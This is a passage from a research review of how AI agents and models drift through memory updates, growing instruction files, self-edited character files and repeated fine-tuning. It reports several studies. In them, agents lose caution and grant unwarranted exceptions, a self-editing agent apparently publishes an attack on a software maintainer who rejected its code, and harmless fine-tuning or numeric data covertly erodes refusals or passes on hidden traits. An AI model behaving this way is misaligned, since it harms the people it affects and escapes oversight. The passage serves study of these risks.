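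Memory design may explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues' agents normally read only the three most relevant records at each step. Once the memory contains three suitable records for most requests, a new record can only replace another in the prompt, so the effect of memory on any single decision stops growing. A sudden change is more likely when one record matches many later requests, as a highly rated refund would. Rewriting can do damage for longer, because each new version is based on the previous one.

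These patterns affect when to compare an agent with its baseline. If the change comes early, the first comparison should too. If it comes suddenly, a regular schedule may miss it, so it makes sense to test the agent again after it grants an unusual exception.

### What rewriting loses

Agents consolidate their records because raw histories grow without limit and a general lesson should apply to more tasks than a single example. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of repeated consolidation.

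They used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions, had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle, and repeated the process. By the tenth pass it solved only about 54% of the same 19 puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the detailed results show it is the share solved.) When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

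The drop from 100% probably overstates the typical loss, since the researchers selected the 19 puzzles for the model's perfect score on them. They repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least sometimes. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten.

In other tests, memory improved performance at first, but performance fell with further updates. In a text-based science simulation, the agent's score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the run ended at 100. In a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from eight examples, but only 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no memory. An operator who tested the memory after eight examples would have had good reason to approve it.

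Zhang's web article, also called *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, gives an example of a lesson deteriorating. The task was to recolour the largest object in a grid. In the first round, the agent's lesson included finding the maximum size. After 49 rewrites, this had become finding the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute". The new version sounds more general but no longer specifies size.

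Zhang attributes this to how language models write. Each new version is a plausible continuation of the previous one, and specific details are the most likely to disappear because they are the least predictable. Over many rewrites, the memory becomes more like the model's prediction of a good lesson. Unless the agent goes back to the original records, nothing corrects the lesson to match what happened.

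To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues varied what the agent could see and do when it updated its memory.

| How the agent updates its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Edits existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons and can see the old ones, but cannot edit or delete them | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but cannot edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
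| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Preventing the agent from editing its lessons raised accuracy by 7 to 21 points, depending on whether it could still delete them. When the agent could only add lessons, hiding the old ones from it raised accuracy by another 20 points. Early lessons therefore seem to distort later ones, even when the agent doesn't change the early ones.

Accuracy also declined with more capable models. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory freely, using four recent models. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy was 40% without memory, peaked at 58% and fell to 48%, so the agent still did better with memory than without it.

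These experiments measured how well agents solved tasks, and a drop in accuracy is not necessarily drift that matters for safety. The danger is clearer when the lost detail limits what the agent may do. In the purchasing example, the manager told the agent to stop asking about small, routine orders. Shortening this to "routine orders" would look like ordinary tidying, but it would remove the limit on size.

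### Ageing over many sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, which tests agents over 50 to 200 simulated sessions of work such as project planning or managing someone's diet and budget. It measures four kinds of memory failure. An agent can lose facts as it compresses its memory, confuse a fact with similar ones, answer with an outdated value, or lose information during maintenance such as replacing the model.

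The table gives results for two of these problems and four of the ten memory systems that Zhu and colleagues tested. "Lost" is the share of facts missing from the memory by the last session. "Outdated" is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an old value.

| Memory | GPT-6 Luna: lost | GPT-6 Luna: outdated | Claude Haiku 5.5: lost | Claude Haiku 5.5: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
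| Raw passages, found by search | 0% | 54% | 0% | 56% |
| Running summary | 56% | 13% | 60% | 35% |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | 97% | 4% | 88% | 13% |
| Notes that the agent manages itself | 9% | 6% | 1% | 4% |

A raw memory store keeps everything, including outdated values, and search often fails to return the latest one. An agent that repeatedly consolidates its memory instead keeps track of recent changes but loses facts that never changed. A spending limit set in the first week and never mentioned again would be at particular risk.

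Replacing the model can also damage a memory that the old model maintained. In the worst case, the replacement reduced the share of facts that survived to the end by 64 percentage points, while the raw stores barely changed. So a company could test a model upgrade with an empty memory, approve it, and then lose limits that the old model had preserved.

Users may not notice any of this. In tests with a raw store, an older model rarely indicated that it lacked an answer, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The agents also did worse when they needed a fact for a task, such as drafting an email to "my gym", than when the researchers asked for it directly. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete.

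### When a preference reaches the wrong task

Memory can also cause problems when the agent has forgotten nothing. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies how remembered personal preferences change the way an agent sets up unrelated professional tools. In one example, the agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses quick data validation over comprehensive validation.

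The researchers wrote 105 scenarios and ran each with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed a preference, such as impatience or thrift. They counted the share of important tool settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memory. If *r<sub>b</sub>* is this share with the preferences and *r<sub>n</sub>* is the share with neutral memories, the drift is

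Δ = *r<sub>b</sub>* − *r<sub>n</sub>*

Across eight models, *r<sub>b</sub>* ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, and *r<sub>n</sub>* from 0.05 to 0.12. The effect persisted when three common memory frameworks stored and retrieved the preferences. These frameworks often removed the personal context, so a remark about someone's private life came back as a general instruction.

Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2 and describe the result as a worst-case test, so these rates do not measure how often drift happens in practice. Some of the drift came from wording shared between memories and tools, such as a memory containing the word "quick" and a tool with a setting of that name. When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios that shared no such words, drift fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

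Real tools do have settings of the vulnerable kind. The researchers scanned the descriptions of 6,062 public tools and flagged 608. They then tried to induce drift in samples of 50, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. In one test, the agent set a new code project to public instead of private, although the code was subject to health-privacy rules. (The researchers copied the tool descriptions into a test system, so no real project was exposed.)

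All the memories in these tests are present from the start, so nothing accumulates over time. But the same combination could arise through separate updates. An agent might store a harmless preference in March and gain a new tool in June. The resulting behaviour would be an interaction effect, which a test of the tool with an empty memory would miss.

### Which memory designs does the evidence favour?

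Several results suggest that agents should keep at least some of their raw records. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded on 54% of simulated household tasks without memory and 90% when it could read its full records. With three methods that rewrote the agent's own records into lessons, it succeeded on between 58% and 79%.

When agents could choose whether to keep a raw record, delete it or consolidate it, they mostly kept raw records and generally did better than agents that had to consolidate after every step. Turning consolidation off entirely worked about as well as leaving the choice to the agent. Choosing which records to keep matters, since these agents also deleted some.

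Rewriting records into lessons sometimes worked better than keeping them raw. On a benchmark of everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one rewriting method and at most 70% with any selection of raw records. Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that frequent rewriting doesn't have to fail. The notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 managed itself lost almost no facts and were rarely out of date, which no raw store in their test achieved. The outcome depends heavily on the model that does the rewriting.

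An agent should probably keep raw records as evidence, consolidate them into lessons only occasionally, and write each lesson from those records instead of from earlier lessons. Facts that change need separate treatment, such as an explicit entry for the current value. Raw records cannot grow forever, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

Storing raw records does more to keep an agent's memory accurate than to keep the agent cautious. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds stored past attempts and their outcomes, so it could pick up the habit from accurate records. Telling an agent to be sceptical of its memories doesn't help much either. When Shao and colleagues instructed their coding agent to treat its memories only as references, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. But keeping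 the original records makes a bad habit easier to trace. Shao and colleagues could find the refund that preceded the collapse because they had a log of it. An operator who has only a merged lesson about refunds and ratings may be unable to tell which case started the problem.

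## How do edits to prompts accumulate, and can they be undone?

An agent looks up a memory when it seems relevant, but it reads its system prompt and self-description before every task, so a line added to either can affect everything it does. These texts are easy to inspect, and anyone who keeps old copies can restore one in seconds. Undoing an edit is harder than restoring the text, because people often no longer know why a line is there, and memories the agent stored under the edited instructions can remain after those instructions are removed.

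### Why instruction files grow

The best evidence comes from coding agents, because many software developers publish their agents' instructions along with a dated record of every edit. The agent reads these instructions from a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, before it works on a project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of these two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories (project folders with their edit histories). In a sample from 307 repositories, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that the files had a median length of 638 words and a maximum of more than 16,000.

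Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled after the file was created. Excluding mass rewrites, the average commit (a saved set of changes) added 4.7 more instructions than it removed.

Growth varied widely around the average. Among files with more than one version, the median file grew by only 19%, and 26.6% of repositories lost instructions. Growth is common, but the paper's claim that these files grow "nearly monotonically" is too strong.

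When an agent makes a mistake, it is easy to add a line telling it not to do that again. Removing a line is riskier, because another line may be hiding its effect. Suppose a prompt contains the instructions "Never write customers' email addresses to the logs" and "Mask personal data in all output". A developer tests the agent without the first line and sees no change, because the second still covers email addresses. A colleague tests it without the second line and sees no change either, because the first is still there. If both delete the line they tested, the agent may start logging email addresses, even though each deletion passed its test.

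A developer would have to test every combination of instructions to rule out such surprises. The median file in Chakrabarti's study ended with 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations. Someone who knows why a line was added can check that one reason instead, but only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason.

Chakrabarti argues that files grow because people forget these reasons. If so, people should become less likely to delete an instruction as it ages, and the edit histories show this pattern. In the model that fitted best, the chance that someone deletes an instruction at a given commit is

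h(a) = 0.072 × e<sup>−0.222a</sup>

where *a* is the instruction's age in commits. The chance is about 6% at the first commit after the instruction appears, and it halves every 3.1 commits. It falls so quickly that, according to the model, nobody ever deletes 74.5% of instructions one at a time.

The decline matters because a constant chance of deletion would eventually stop the growth. If a file gained five instructions with every commit and each instruction had a constant 3% chance of deletion per commit, the file would level off at about 167 instructions. With the declining chance, it would have about 380 after 100 commits and would keep growing. Steady deletion would act as the correcting force in the earlier model of accumulation, but forgetting weakens that force.

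The 74.5% figure extrapolates well beyond the data, which contain only about 12 commits per repository outside mass rewrites. The evidence that developers forget the reasons for instructions is stronger. Older instructions were less likely to be deleted, whereas the opposite would be expected if instructions mainly went out of date. Early deletion of the worst instructions could also explain this pattern, but a model of that process fitted the data poorly. Developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which is consistent with remembering the reasons for them, although they may simply feel freer to delete what they wrote themselves.

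Chakrabarti also tested the explanation in an experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 maintained a prompt for writing tasks whose requirements it could not see. After each round, it received vague complaints, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences, and could add or delete instructions. In one version, it also attached a comment to each instruction recording the failure that prompted it. The model maintaining the prompt could read these comments later, but the model doing the writing never saw them.

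After 51 rounds, the prompts without comments were about three times as long as the reference prompts, while those with comments were only 1.4% longer. Keeping the reasons in comments therefore stopped the growth, but the prompts met no more of the hidden requirements. Both versions met 44%, compared with about 86% for the reference prompts.

Prompts grew more when more capable models maintained them. Without comments, prompts that Haiku maintained for 15 rounds ended at 1.7 times the reference length, and those that Claude Opus 5 maintained ended at 6.7 times. Comments reduced the growth more for Opus than for Haiku, but Opus's prompts were still about 3.2 times as long as the reference.

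### What happens when someone cuts the file

Rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file accounted for about 67% of deleted instructions. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and ten commits after their first rewrite. The rewrite cut the median number of instructions by 73%. The files then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

A rewrite could serve as a trajectory review, because whoever does it has a reason to consider the whole file. But cutting many lines at once can remove requirements that still matter. Chakrabarti tested this on tasks from 11 real repositories, using two AI models to judge whether an agent met the requirements that applied.

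| Instructions the agent received | Average number | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| The file before its rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The file after the repository's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| The old file, pruned by an AI model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| The old file, pruned by an AI model with comments reconstructed from the edit history | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The sample is small, but the edit histories also suggest that rewrites remove useful lines. When developers added an instruction that repeated an earlier one, 60% of the time they were restoring something a rewrite had removed.

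Pruning with comments did best in Chakrabarti's writing experiment, but the experiment did not include requirements that apply only rarely. Pruning could be dangerous for safety rules, because an instruction that prevents a rare accident may have no visible effect for months. The paper recommends that a person stay involved in deletions and that automated pruning leave safety-relevant instructions alone.

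An edit can also reach only some of the agents that work on a project. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that 42.2% of highly popular repositories with instruction files keep them in several formats. Often this causes no trouble, because one file just points to another. But *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* found 2,388 repositories with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and 598 of them keep separate content in each. If a developer corrects a rule in only one of the two files, different agents will follow different rules.

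This evidence shows how instructions pile up without anyone reviewing the whole, but Chakrabarti's field data count instructions rather than changes in behaviour. The developers' notes do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that prompts grow until agents become "non-functional". In 1,018 short descriptions attached to rewrites, developers mentioned 5% of the time that the file had grown too long or needed trimming, and never mentioned that it had stopped working. The data come only from public code projects, so they may not describe the system prompts of commercial products.

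### When an agent edits its own description

Some agents can edit the file that describes their character, which Tallam compares to a constitution. An agent that reads this file before every task may act on an edit immediately. By contrast, writing "I am decisive" in a diary does not make a person decisive, and if the person does change, other people have time to notice.

The best-known possible case is MJ Rathbun, an agent that contributed to open-source software in early 2026. It proposed a change to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change, and a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the self-description file that the agent's anonymous operator later released. The file contained an instruction to have strong opinions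 and the line "Don't stand down". It ended with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was, which also appears in the default file of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent.

The operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down and another about free speech were added to the file. Shambaugh thinks the agent's own edits may have made the file more combative over time, but several lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His best guess is that the operator wrote several lines of the file and the agent added or changed others.

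Nobody has published the file's edit history, so it is unclear whether self-editing caused the attack. Comparing the released file with the OpenClaw default shows which lines differ, but not who changed them or in what order. The operator also switched the agent between models from several providers, and a new model might interpret the same file differently. MJ Rathbun is therefore not a confirmed case of compositional drift, though it does show that people let agents rewrite their own character with little supervision.

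### Which changes are hardest to govern?

A self-description is only one of the things that can change, and Tallam proposes a framework for comparing them. It divides an agent into five layers: pretraining (initial training on a large body of text), post-training (later training that shapes how the model behaves), self-description, memory, and any changes to the weights after deployment. These differ from the five parts in the purchasing example because Tallam splits the weights into three layers, counts role prompts as part of the self-description, and includes no layer for tools.

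Each layer receives a score for governance load, a rough measure of how hard it is to oversee:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, *c* is how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* is how easily someone can reverse a change, and *o* is how easily someone can observe it. All four range from 0 to 1. The small constant ε, which Tallam sets at 0.05, stops the score from becoming infinite when a layer is almost impossible to observe. For memory, Tallam's values give

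g = 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.61

| Layer | Rate of change (μ) | Effect on behaviour (*c*) | Reversibility (*r*) | Observability (*o*) | Load (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
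| Weight changes after deployment | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The inputs are illustrative, and Tallam presents the formula as a conceptual tool rather than a calibrated measure. Still, the formula helps explain why the layer that changes most often isn't necessarily the hardest to oversee. The self-description has the highest rate of change in the table, but its score stays low because people can read it and restore an old copy.

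The ranking depends heavily on whether the operator keeps backups. Daily copies of an agent's memory might raise the memory's reversibility from 0.35 to 0.9, which would lower its load from 0.61 to 0.09. Saved copies of the weights would lower the load for weight changes in the same way. The table therefore best describes agents whose operators keep few backups.

The formula also scores each layer separately, so it leaves out the memories an agent stores while using an edited description. Those memories remain after someone restores the original. Tallam expects restoring the description to work less well the longer people wait, and ran two experiments to test whether it also restores the agent's old behaviour.

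### Does the old behaviour return with the old description?

In the first experiment, the agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original description told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this description with instructions to be concise and decisive and to minimise caveats. The agent then received a series of messages from a user who valued speed, and decided whether to store them. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the agent's memory.

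The test consisted of five workplace problems, such as what to do about an odd payment request just below the amount that triggers a manual check. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
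| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam summarises the result with a hysteresis ratio, the share of a behavioural change that remains after someone reverses the visible update. (In physics, hysteresis describes effects such as a piece of iron that stays partly magnetised after the magnet is gone.) For the decisive style, the ratio is

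H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change remained. The same calculation gives 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. Anyone who read only the restored file would have expected a careful agent, but the agent's behaviour no longer matched the file well.

This would also change the table of governance loads. The self-description has a reversibility of 0.95 because people can easily restore the text. If only 32% of the behaviour comes back with it, a value of 0.32 might be fairer, and the load would rise from 0.02 to 0.32.

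But the experiment does not show that the edited description caused the lasting change. The user's messages also asked for fast answers with few caveats, and one asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". Tallam did not test an agent that kept the original description throughout, which might have stored the same requests and become just as brisk. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect, and the agent would have been doing what its user asked.

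The measurements are also coarse. The edited agent got the highest possible score for decisiveness even without memory, so the scale could not show whether memory made the style stronger. Each average covers only five problems, and the agent and its judge came from the same family of models.

The second experiment was a pilot for a larger study. Tallam tested two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten tasks and collected 240 responses. This time the memory was a fixed list of 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks. Tallam compared the responses using software rather than a judge. The software converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the embedding of the original agent's response to the same task.

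| Condition | Distance from original, GPT-4o mini | Distance from original, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description, with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

For each task, Tallam divided the distance after the restoration by the distance with the edit and memory, then averaged these hysteresis ratios. The averages were 0.784 for GPT-4o mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were well above 0.30, the threshold Tallam set in advance for going ahead with the larger study. A second measure, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, gave ratios above 0.9, but it is sensitive to differences in length.

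The fixed memory avoids the problem of users asking for speed, but it creates a more serious one. The list was the same whichever description the agent had, so after the restoration the model read only the original description and the list, and nothing in its input came from the edit. Apart from random variation, it would have given the same responses if nobody had ever edited the description. The ratios of about 0.79 therefore reflect the effect of adding 50 questions and answers to the prompt, and cannot show that an edit still affects responses after it is undone.

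The response lengths fit this reading. GPT-4o mini wrote 1,580 characters on average with the original description alone, but 575 with the same description and the list. The short answers in the list probably led the model to write short answers too.

Even without this problem, the distances would be hard to interpret. They measure how far a response is from the original but not in which direction, so a restored agent could score as high as an edited one while behaving quite differently from it. The pilot also doesn't measure how much the original agent's responses vary between runs, because it compares each original response only with itself. If two runs typically differed by 0.10 (an invented figure), subtracting that from GPT-4o mini's average distances would lower their ratio from 0.76 to about 0.5.

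Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the effect of memory from the effect of any change in context, and that it had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. The larger study, which was still only planned in the May 2026 version of the paper, would add this condition and another that replaces the memory with filler text of the same length. It would collect 2,700 responses from three models.

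The filler condition would help to show whether any added text changes the responses as much as the memory does. Clearing the memory is not very informative, because the model then gets the same input as the original agent, so the responses should match apart from random variation. In a better test, the researcher would give one agent the original description and another the edited one, set them the same tasks, and let each write its own memory. The researcher would then give both agents the original description while keeping their memories. If their behaviour still differed by more than chance, the edit would have caused the difference.

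Neither experiment tested whether small changes accumulate. Each used one deliberate edit, and in the first experiment that edit was enough to push the decisive style to the top of the scale. Their results on reversal therefore apply to a single known change, which should be easier to undo than a series of edits that nobody noticed adding up.

### What a full reversal involves

If every update to an agent changed only text, the operator can in principle reverse them all by restoring everything the model reads, including its memory. The old behaviour should then return, provided that the tools are the same and the provider still offers the same version of the model. If it does not, the operator probably left some of the changed text in place.

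Restoring everything can remove useful changes along with harmful ones. If the clinics restored the purchasing agent's whole January system in August, they would remove its bad habits, but also the approvals the manager meant to give and anything else useful the agent had learned since. If they restored only the system prompt, the agent would again have an instruction to confirm every order, but its memory would still contain an approved glove supplier and a series of pallet orders, which it might treat as confirmation for the next order.

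The clinics could instead restore the prompt and remove only the memories that the later instructions had shaped. To do this, they would need to know when the agent stored each record and which instructions were in force then. The agent would also have to rewrite any consolidated lesson that drew on the removed memories, which it could do only if the clinics had kept the original records.

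## How does drift build up in a model's weights?

Reviewers can't read retrained weights as they would an edited prompt, so they depend on tests. But training can change behaviour that the tests don't cover.

### Why training for one aim changes other behaviour

Many of the same weights contribute to both a model's refusals and its coding skills, so training that improves one can alter the other.

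Each training step moves the weights a small distance in the direction that most reduces *L*, the model's error on the training examples. Let *S* be a safety score that nobody is tracking. A step of size η changes it by approximately

ΔS ≈ −η (∇S · ∇L)

Here ∇S and ∇L are the directions that raise *S* and *L* fastest. If they are at right angles, a training step barely changes the safety score, but if they point partly the same way, a step that reduces the error also reduces the safety score. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because each step is calculated from *L* alone.

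A model can also forget to refuse harmful requests when it is trained on a new task. Training data for coding, for example, normally contain no such requests, so the model gets no practice in refusing them. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while it learns new ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, point to earlier findings that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. Refusals may therefore be especially easy to lose, because a small change in how a model tends to begin its responses could determine whether it refuses.

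Rewards can also reinforce a trait that nobody intended. Rewarding answers that users like also encourages flattery, which may be part of why GPT-4o became sycophantic after an OpenAI update. Rewarding completed tasks teaches the model to attempt every task, since it never gets the reward when it refuses.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. Later work suggests that selecting the data carefully helps only partly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models were fine-tuned on just 100 harmless examples, chosen because they conflicted least with safety training, and the attack success rate still exceeded 52% in every condition. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters for harmful content do not solve the problem either, because harmless examples contain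 nothing for them to detect.

### Models that train themselves

Shao and colleagues tested how a model's safety changes when it produces its own training data. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and earns rewards when its solutions run correctly. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights before and after this training, using tests that included the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and more than 21,000 cases in SALAD-Bench. Every model became less safe, although the coding problems contained no openly harmful material.

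To see how the decline developed, they trained two of the 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually, unlike the sudden collapse they found in an agent's memory. The published curves are smoothed, so they show the overall trend more reliably than the change in any ten-step interval.

Some of these starting models were "base" models, which makes the result harder to interpret. They had not yet had the training that usually teaches a model to refuse, so self-training could only erode whatever caution they had picked up earlier. Two other systems provide better evidence. One, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, had already gone through safety training, and it became less safe on a 2,000-case test for agents after training on automatically generated planning tasks.

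The other was SEAgent, which operates a computer and has 7 billion weights. During training, it practised on tasks of increasing difficulty that focused on its recent failures. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. The original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but the retrained agent carried out such instructions and clicked on such sites. Safety fell in most of the benchmark's risk categories.

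This kind of self-training is close to compositional drift, since many small updates, each meant to improve coding or computer use, produced a loss of caution that nobody chose. It also leaves little opportunity for step review, because no person looks at the data between updates.

### Do the losses from harmless fine-tuning add up?

Companies more often fine-tune a model several times for different purposes. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six task orders and tested each version on 240 harmful requests.

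The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B, which started at 5.8%.

| Order of training | After the first task | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
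| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

Every order left the model less safe than it started, but the losses did not add up. Training on code first raised the rate by 24.6 points, summaries first by 22.9 and science first by 4.6. Adding these increases to the starting rate of 5.8% gives 57.9%, which is higher than the final rate for any order. Later training sometimes reversed part of the loss. Training on code after summaries and science lowered the rate from 38.8% to 24.6%.

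The updates also interacted. Science training raised the rate by 4.6 points on the original model, but by 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came after the other two tasks. A company that tested this update on the original model would have greatly underestimated its effect when applied last.

The second model, Mistral-7B, showed a similar pattern, with its attack success rate rising from 52.1% to between 57.9% and 76.2%. Both models also became less safe after three rounds of training only on code, so the decline did not require a variety of tasks.

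Guo and colleagues tracked Llama-2-7B through five successive fine-tunings, on medicine, law, code, finance and science. Their safety score averages the refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and the absence of social bias. It fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first round, then to 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. The losses grew over the first three rounds and then shrank. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to refusals approaching a minimum, but refusals are only one of the score's three parts.

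In their study, the order of the first three tasks made little difference, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, by contrast, found a large effect of order, which chance is unlikely to explain because three repeats of one order ended within a few points of each other. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the effect of order may depend on which tasks a company combines.

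Losses of caution therefore tend to accumulate, though they sometimes partly reverse, and they slow down when little is left. This evidence comes from fine-tuning fairly small models three to five times in a row, and much larger models may behave differently.

Many of these updates would fail a step review that included harmful requests. A single round of code training raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate by more than 20 points, which a competent reviewer should notice. But a reviewer who checked only the new skill would judge the update a success. The reviewer might even see an extra benefit, because the fine-tuned Llama model also refused fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Its refusal rate on a set of these requests fell from 72.4% to 11.1% on average across three of the orders. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that tests quality and safety together, found that output quality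 often held steady or improved while harmful behaviour returned.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reviewers can also miss a change because the data that cause it look unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
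2. The researcher discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A "student" model, which starts as a copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining lists. It never sees the instruction about cats.
4. The researcher asks the student to name its favourite animal, and it often answers "cat".

The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student that started with the same weights can learn to reproduce those numbers by changing its weights in a similar direction, which also changes what it says about animals. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that this can happen when teacher and student share a starting point.

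Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the signal can be very simple. They generated lists by drawing each number independently, matching only how often the teacher used it. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models, so other patterns matter too. A person reading the lists would be unlikely to notice that some numbers appeared slightly too often.

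Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer requires the student and teacher to share a starting model, at least when the data are numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, which supports that conclusion. Tang and colleagues tested many more combinations and found some transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did.

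| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median increase among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is more common and much stronger with one. These models were small, with at most about a billion weights.

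Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which many of the experiments use. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison, adjusting the size of the training steps for each method. They also found almost no transfer when they trained all the weights on 25,800 lists, but transfer appeared when they used far more data. Tang and colleagues also produced transfer without LoRA. The effect is probably not limited to LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce.

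Testing can miss an inherited trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's exact preference would miss.

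Most of these experiments use strong preferences for animals or similar things, which researchers gave the model deliberately. A preference for owls is easy to measure, but a slight loss of caution that a model acquired by accident may not pass to another model in the same way.

### From one model generation to the next

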